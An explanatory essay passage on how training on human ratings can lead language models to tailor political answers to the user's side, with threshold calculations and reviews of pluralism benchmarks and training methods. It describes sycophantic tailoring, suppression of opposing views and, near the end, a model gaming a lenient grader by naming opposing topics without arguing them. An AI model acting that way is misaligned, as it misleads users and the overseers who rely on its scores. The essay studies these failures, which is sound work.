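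Prolific faces the same uncertainty at a larger scale. Its best models predicted about 66% of people's choices from the conversations, and it can't say whether the remaining third reflects tastes the models missed or choices people would make differently on another day. It plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers build a small number of such repeats into every dataset. For balanced answers, developers could ask people which of two answers is fairer, then show them the same pair some weeks later in reverse order and ask which is more helpful. They would also need to repeat the pair with the same question, to separate the effect of changing the question from ordinary changes of mind.

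## What training on ratings teaches a model that can tell the user's side

None of the large collections of ratings shows how people on each side of an issue choose between a balanced answer and one that takes a side. The approval scores from Stray and colleagues still allow a rough prediction of what such choices would teach a model. If the model can't infer the user's side, training should favour balanced answers. If it usually can, training should favour answers that agree with the user, even with the same raters and the same preferences.

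### What a correct guess is worth

Stray and colleagues did not make the calculation that follows, but it uses only their averages. Across the conservative and liberal sides together, readers gave 0.745 to an answer for their own side, 0.685 to a balanced answer and 0.475 to an answer for the opposing side. Suppose that a developer rewards a model according to the approval its answers receive, and that half the raters are on each side:

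| What the model knows | Balanced answer | Best single-side answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater's side | 0.685 | 0.61 |
| The rater's side | 0.685 | 0.745 |

The figure of 0.61 for a single-side answer is the average of 0.745 from the half of raters it pleases and 0.475 from the half it annoys. A balanced answer does better than that average by 0.075 when the user's side is unknown, but falls 0.06 short of an answer that takes the user's side when it is known. Sorensen and colleagues expected human feedback to encourage Overton pluralism only to the extent that users prefer it, and called for more study. On these figures, the same preferences can push a model toward balanced or one-sided answers, depending on whether it can tell the user's side.

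Usually a model can make a guess about the user's side but can't be sure. If it writes for the side it thinks the user is on, a correct guess gains 0.06 over a balanced answer and a wrong guess costs 0.21. Let *q* be the probability that the guess is correct. Tailoring the answer pays when

0.06*q* > 0.21(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.21/0.27 ≈ 0.78.

A wrong guess loses three and a half times as much as a correct guess gains, so to avoid a net loss, the model has to be right at least three and a half times as often as it is wrong.

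The same threshold applies to a model that has no information about individual users but is trained on a lopsided panel's ratings. If more than about 78% of raters are on one side, an answer that always argues for that side gets more approval than a balanced one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found such a majority on carbon emissions, where 49 of 60 Americans (82%) wanted strict rules. If the other 11 all counted as opponents and everyone rated answers as Stray and colleagues' participants did on average, an answer arguing for strict rules would score 0.70 and a balanced one 0.69. On gun control, about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, well below the threshold.

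The more a balanced answer lowers one side's ratings, the less sure a model must be that the user is on that side before a one-sided answer scores better on average. On abortion, the conservative side's loss was 26%, but the researchers leave unclear whether this means 26% of the score or 26 points on the scale. If it means 26% of a score of 0.74, the loss is about 0.19, and a conservative answer scores better once the model is about 52% sure that the user is on the conservative side. If it means 26 points, the threshold falls to about 45%, so a conservative answer would beat a balanced one even with an evenly divided panel. These estimates use the averages for all issues in place of the other abortion scores.

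Improving balanced answers would give a model less reason to tailor its answers to the user's side. If a developer raised approval of balanced answers from 0.685 to 0.715 on both sides, tailoring would raise approval by only 0.03 when the model guessed the user's side correctly and lower it by 0.24 when it guessed wrong. The model would have to guess correctly about 89% of the time to break even. A developer who doesn't want a model to tailor its politics therefore has a reason to make balanced answers clearer and more informative, as well as to hide users' opinions from the model during training.

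### Who wrote the question

Users often reveal their side without stating it. Eight of the ten questions that Stray and colleagues used for each issue leaned one way or the other. If a person asks whether a pollution tax wouldn't be the best way to fight climate change, a model can reasonably infer that she probably supports one. Earlier messages in the conversation may provide more evidence.

A reward model can learn to score answers higher for accepting a question's lean only if raters tend to share that lean. They probably do when they write their own questions, as participants in PRISM and HUMAINE did. Stray and colleagues' participants read randomly assigned answers to strangers' questions, so the wording of a question was unrelated to the reader's opinion.

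A fairly simple option for developers is therefore to assign politically loaded questions to raters at random. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax would then rate answers to the same loaded question. On an evenly divided issue, the question's lean would predict a rater's side only half the time, far below the 78% threshold. However, raters would be judging answers to questions they had not asked, and might overlook whether an answer met the questioner's needs.

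*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes a more general result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia. They compared the answers a model might give, before preference training, to a question that reveals the user's belief. If the answers that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than the rest, training at first moves the model towards endorsement. The approval scores meet this condition. If the model were equally likely to agree, present both sides or disagree, endorsing answers would average 0.745 and the others 0.58. Even if the model never disagreed, endorsing answers would still lead by 0.06.

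A lead of 0.06 sounds too small to matter, but training can turn it into a large difference in behaviour. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective. The developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty, τ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and so a stronger push towards high rewards. In the best solution to this problem, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/τ), where *r* is its reward. If the three kinds of answer start out equally likely and the reward equals approval, the shares after training are:

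| Rater's side | Penalty τ | Agrees | Balanced | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.20 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Unknown | 0.05 | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| Known | 0.20 | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Known | 0.05 | 77% | 23% | under 1% |

With the weaker penalty, a model that knew the user's side would agree with the user about three times as often as it gave a balanced answer. Readers approved of the two kinds of answer almost equally, but training favors the one with the higher score. The values of τ are illustrative, since a real reward model has its own scale.

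### Why approval might mispredict choice

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that average approval predicts which of two answers people would choose. Suppose that, of 100 readers, 20 would rate the balanced answer three steps lower than the answer for their own side, 36 would rate it one step higher, and 44 would rate the two equally. Average approval of the balanced answer would still be 0.06 lower. But if the 44 readers split evenly when forced to choose, the balanced answer would win 58% of the choices. A reward model trained on those choices would favour the balanced answer even if it were given each rater's side.

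The error could also be in the opposite direction. Many readers who give both answers the same rating might pick the agreeing one when they see them side by side. Ruth, the invented opponent of the death penalty, would do this if she had rated both answers 4. The balanced answer would then lose by much more than the averages suggest, and the threshold would be lower than 78%. Stray and colleagues' ratings of single answers don't show which possibility is closer to the truth.

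The calculation also assumes that an agreeing chatbot would only argue for the user's side, but a real one might compliment her for holding the opinion too. If that raised her approval from 0.745 to 0.80, the model would need to guess her side correctly only about 65% of the time. The 0.80 is hypothetical, but some increase is plausible because Rathje and colleagues found that validation is what people enjoy. Praise could also backfire, since users in Sun and Wang's experiment found a chatbot that both agreed with them and complimented them the least sincere.

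The calculation also assumes that all raters on a side are alike and that the model can give only three kinds of answer. A model could present both sides but give the user's side the stronger argument or the last word. If users approved of this slightly more than of an even treatment, training might produce it well before the model started giving openly one-sided answers. A test that checked only whether both sides appeared would miss this slant.

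### Fewer opposing views after the user states a belief

The prediction can be partly tested without ratings. If models have learned to tailor answers to users, they should present fewer opposing views once the user's belief is revealed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models' coverage of different views fell systematically when the user's belief became known.

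PluralEval starts from 1,200 Reddit discussions about economics, politics and personal conflicts. A language model breaks the comments into single opinions, and an algorithm groups the opinions that make the same point. These groups form the list of views that an ideal answer would include. The researchers then ask a model for, say, ten plausible opinions on the question in a single reply, and another model checks which views on the list appear in that reply. If a discussion contains eight distinct views and the reply includes six of them, coverage is 6/8, or 0.75. If the model includes only four after the user reveals her own opinion, coverage falls to 0.5.

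For this experiment the researchers kept only discussions with enough contradictory views, since there would be no opposing views to suppress if everyone agreed. According to the conference's reviewers, the loss fell disproportionately on views that opposed the user's. The calculation predicts this pattern. It is more troubling here than in an ordinary conversation because the user had explicitly asked for a range of opinions. Someone who asks for ten views and gets ten variations on her own may reasonably conclude that few people disagree with her.

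Stating a belief also affected the models' judgements of what other people think. Mundada and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pairs of opinions about personal conflicts and asked which was more popular on Reddit. In an additional test with randomly chosen pairs, the model was right 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% of the time with one. This difference of about six percentage points measures the fall in accuracy at predicting popularity, not the fall in coverage.

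The evidence has some weak points. When two people checked 100 of the automated judgements about whether a view appeared in a reply, they agreed with the judging model 80% of the time. Most disagreements arose because the model accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all the tested models alike, so comparisons between them still hold. That is reasonable, but a lenient check could hide some of the loss if a model kept mentioning the other side's topics while softening its arguments. The researchers also have not shown that readers see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic, and Reddit users are not typical of the public.

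The experiment doesn't establish that training on ratings caused the effect, because all the tested models had already had such training. The senior reviewer who summarised the assessments nevertheless wrote that the experiments convincingly show that preference training tends to induce sycophancy. Models might have picked up some of the habit earlier, from text in which people reply to others who share their opinions. Another reviewer suggested comparing models before and after preference training, but Mundada and colleagues replied that they would leave this for future work. If ratings are responsible, the fall in coverage should be larger after preference training than before it in the same model.

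### Diversity across users and diversity within an answer

A model that tailors its answers to each user's views can look pluralistic to anyone who studies all its answers together. Suppose that 50 supporters and 50 opponents of gun control question a chatbot, and it agrees with every one of them. Half of its answers favor stricter laws and half oppose them, matching the split among users, but no user has read an argument against her own view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes such pluralism as "real in the marginal, absent in the conditional". The marginal is the distribution of all the model's answers, and the conditional is the distribution of its answers to people who have expressed a particular view.

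Developers who test a model by asking each question once, in neutral wording, would not detect tailoring. A better test is to ask about the same issue from both sides. *VAL-Bench* (2025) does this with 115,000 pairs of prompts about controversies described on Wikipedia. The two prompts in each pair are framed to draw out opposing stances, and a language model judges whether both answers take the same position or both stay neutral. People's annotations supported the judge's assessments. Consistency ranged from about 10% to about 80% across leading models, and only Anthropic's Claude models reached high levels.

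The wide range suggests that a model doesn't have to follow the framing of a question. The developers of the tested models all had access to human preferences of some kind, yet they got very different results. A consistent model can still be biased, though, as it would be if it argued for gun control whatever the user said.

### OvertonScore and the views an answer represents

Developers don't have to reward the approval of whoever happens to be rating. One alternative is to reward an answer for the number of views it represents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure this with the OvertonScore. For one question, coverage is the number of distinct views that an answer represents divided by the number of distinct views people hold:

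Coverage(*M*, *x*) = (views represented in *M*'s answer to *x*) / |*W(x)*|.

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions. An answer represents a view if the people who hold it give the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective. A second version weights each view by the number of people who hold it. In the example about carbon emissions, the 60 participants fell into three groups:

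| Answer | Views it represents | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | Strict rules (49 people) | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Regulate, but consider the economy (3 people) | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| An ideal answer | Both of these and "let companies emit" (8 people) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama recommended "a balanced approach" to growth and emissions, which is a compromise policy rather than a balanced answer. It satisfied three people who wanted that compromise, while those at either end felt poorly represented. The example also shows a weakness of the unweighted score, because a group of three counts as much as a group of 49 even though the smaller group's average depends on very few ratings.

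In the full study, 1,208 Americans each wrote a short opinion on three questions from a pool of 60, rated eight models' answers to each question, and voted on at least ten other participants' opinions. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political ones from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and the other 45 came from PRISM and covered subjects such as work, religion and family. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. This meant they didn't have to ask a language model which views were reasonable, but they could identify only views that participants expressed.

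The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and only Google's Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. A model that represented exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169, so the models typically represented a little over two views per question. Counting every view that any of the eight models represented would have raised the score to only 0.687.

Coverage was worst on political questions, where the best model scored 0.36, slightly below the worst model's score on the PRISM questions. DeepSeek's V3 came last on political questions and first on the others. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, which is what a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, making it harder for an answer to reach an average of 4. All eight models date from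 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

### Coverage compared with equal approval

Covering more views and winning equal approval would often require similar answers, but the two targets reward different changes. Stray and colleagues point out that the OvertonScore improves whenever an answer represents another view. Under maximum equal approval, adding a view counts against an answer if it leaves another group less satisfied or makes the answer harder to read. A 150-word answer to the gun control question, with 40 words for an opening and closing, could give about 55 words to each of two sides or 18 to each of the six positions that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. The six-way answer would score higher on coverage if each group still felt well represented, which would be hard to achieve in 18 words.

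The fixed cut-off also makes coverage insensitive to some changes that readers would notice. A group's view still counts as represented if its average rating drops from 5 to 4, and the answer gets no credit if another group's average rises from 2 to 3.9. Approval scores would reflect both changes. However, coverage takes into account small groups that a division into two sides would ignore.

Both targets would remove much of the incentive to tailor answers if developers scored each answer on the reactions of people from every side. If they rewarded the lower of the two sides' approval scores, a balanced answer would score 0.68 on average, a conservative answer 0.48 and a liberal one 0.47. Even if the model could tell that the user was conservative, a conservative answer would not score higher, because liberals' disapproval would still count against it. Developers would need ratings from both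 sides for the same answer, which large preference datasets seldom provide.

They would also have to decide whose views to include. Wu and Bodhwani note that benchmarks build their reference sets differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use explicit judgements from recruited Americans, whereas PluralEval draws on existing online discussions. Each can measure coverage only of the views its method captures. A model that scored perfectly on American views of gun control might omit positions common in Japan, so Wu and Bodhwani want benchmark developers to state which population each benchmark represents.

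### Reinforcement learning for coverage

Fu and colleagues trained small models to cover more views. They started from a dataset of 218,000 perspectives on social situations, which a machine wrote and people later reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and added perspectives where needed, so that each situation had at least five. The models learned to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user.

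The reward has three parts. The first is the share of reference perspectives that match something on the model's list. An algorithm matches sentences by meaning and uses each one only once, which prevents a single vague sentence from counting as a match for several views. The second is the share of items on the list that are distinct, and the third is a small bonus for following the format. If a list of five contains one repetition and matches three of six reference perspectives, it scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.8 for distinctness, before weighting. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

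Training a three-billion-parameter Alibaba model to cover multiple perspectives raised its score much more than asking for them in the prompt. The model averaged 16.6 on the main test with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without such a request. It also scored 37.4% higher, in relative terms, than a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on a measure of accuracy.

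These comparisons use automated judges. One checks whether a passage in the answer implies a reference view, and further tests use GPT-5.4 and an automated version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark. The comparisons are good evidence that the model lists more of the reference views, but no evidence that people like the answers or think they treat their side fairly. The reference views also came from a machine, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer covers what people who disagree on an issue actually believe.

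### Reinforcement learning for a neutral point of view

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Google researchers Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) based another training target on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They needed only 300 examples, which four expert writers drafted and critiqued in rounds. Three to five people rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5. The dataset deliberately includes bad answers, such as an indignant argument for letting 18-year-olds drink, which scored 0.

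The most useful questions for the problem of tailoring are the ones that express an opinion. In one, the user insists that the drinking age should never be lowered and asks the model to agree. An answer that described the arguments for 18 and for 21 got a score of 4, because the annotators judged its neutrality regardless of the user's opinion. Training on such scores doesn't reward a model for siding with the user. Ordinary preference data from the same exchange could reward agreement, if the user also chose the winning answer.

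The researchers compared several ways of training on these examples. The best was parameter-efficient reinforcement learning, which adjusts only a small part of the model and so makes it less likely to memorise a small dataset. With this method, 99.08% of answers met the neutrality standard, compared with 97.06% for the strongest alternative. The gains in quality were larger, with the share of answers that included supporting details rising from 60.25% to 85.21% and the share that avoided oversimplification from 68.74% to 91.43%. The model did equally well on 30 topics that were not in the training examples.

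The gains in detail are encouraging, because readers complained of oversimplification in nearly half the cases where they disliked Stray and colleagues' balanced answers. But Hoffmann and colleagues measured how well answers met a definition of neutrality, not how supporters and opponents of each policy reacted. Under their definition, unlike Wikipedia's, widely held moral positions can carry the same weight as peer-reviewed studies, because the researchers wanted people on each side to feel represented. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus, so their results don't show how the model would handle the questions on which critics most fear false balance.

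Neutrality can be the wrong target in personal advice. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the training method PlurPO on four datasets and reports less sycophancy on all of them. In one test, two people describe the same dispute, each from their own side, and a sycophantic model tells both that they are in the right. The PlurPO model did this less often than the other models. It also wrongly criticised both people about as often as it excused both, so its errors did not systematically favour the user. In another test, people say they intend to do something harmful, and the researchers want the model to take an explicit position because a user might read silence about the harm as approval. Training a model to be neutral about everything would make it worse at this.

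### How the companies test their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published tests of political bias. OpenAI sorts its test questions by ideology and by how strongly they lean, and Stray and colleagues adapted this approach for their questions from Reddit. Including charged questions from both sides can help a company notice if a model changes its position to suit the user.

Stray and colleagues describe these tests, and a similar one from Meta, as proprietary and their methods as opaque. They object that all three look only for a slant towards American liberals or conservatives, a division that fits some issues badly, including the death penalty. They add that none tests how people evaluate the answers or rigorously defines "balance", "bias" or "neutral". A company could therefore report that its model had become less biased without knowing whether users on either side would agree.

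Hall also criticizes tests in which one language model grades another, arguing that the grades often differ from the public's judgments. The evidence from research benchmarks is mixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how well people would feel represented, and its ranking of models closely matched the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). They recommend using it to narrow down a list of models before a study with people, not to replace the study.

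A grader can rank whole models correctly and still misjudge many individual answers, because errors in both directions tend to cancel out in an average. These errors matter more in training, which rewards individual answers, including those the grader scores too highly. A model trained with a grader as lenient as PluralEval's could learn to mention the topic of an opposing argument without making the argument. Its test scores would improve, and only people who hold the opposing view might notice that the argument was missing.
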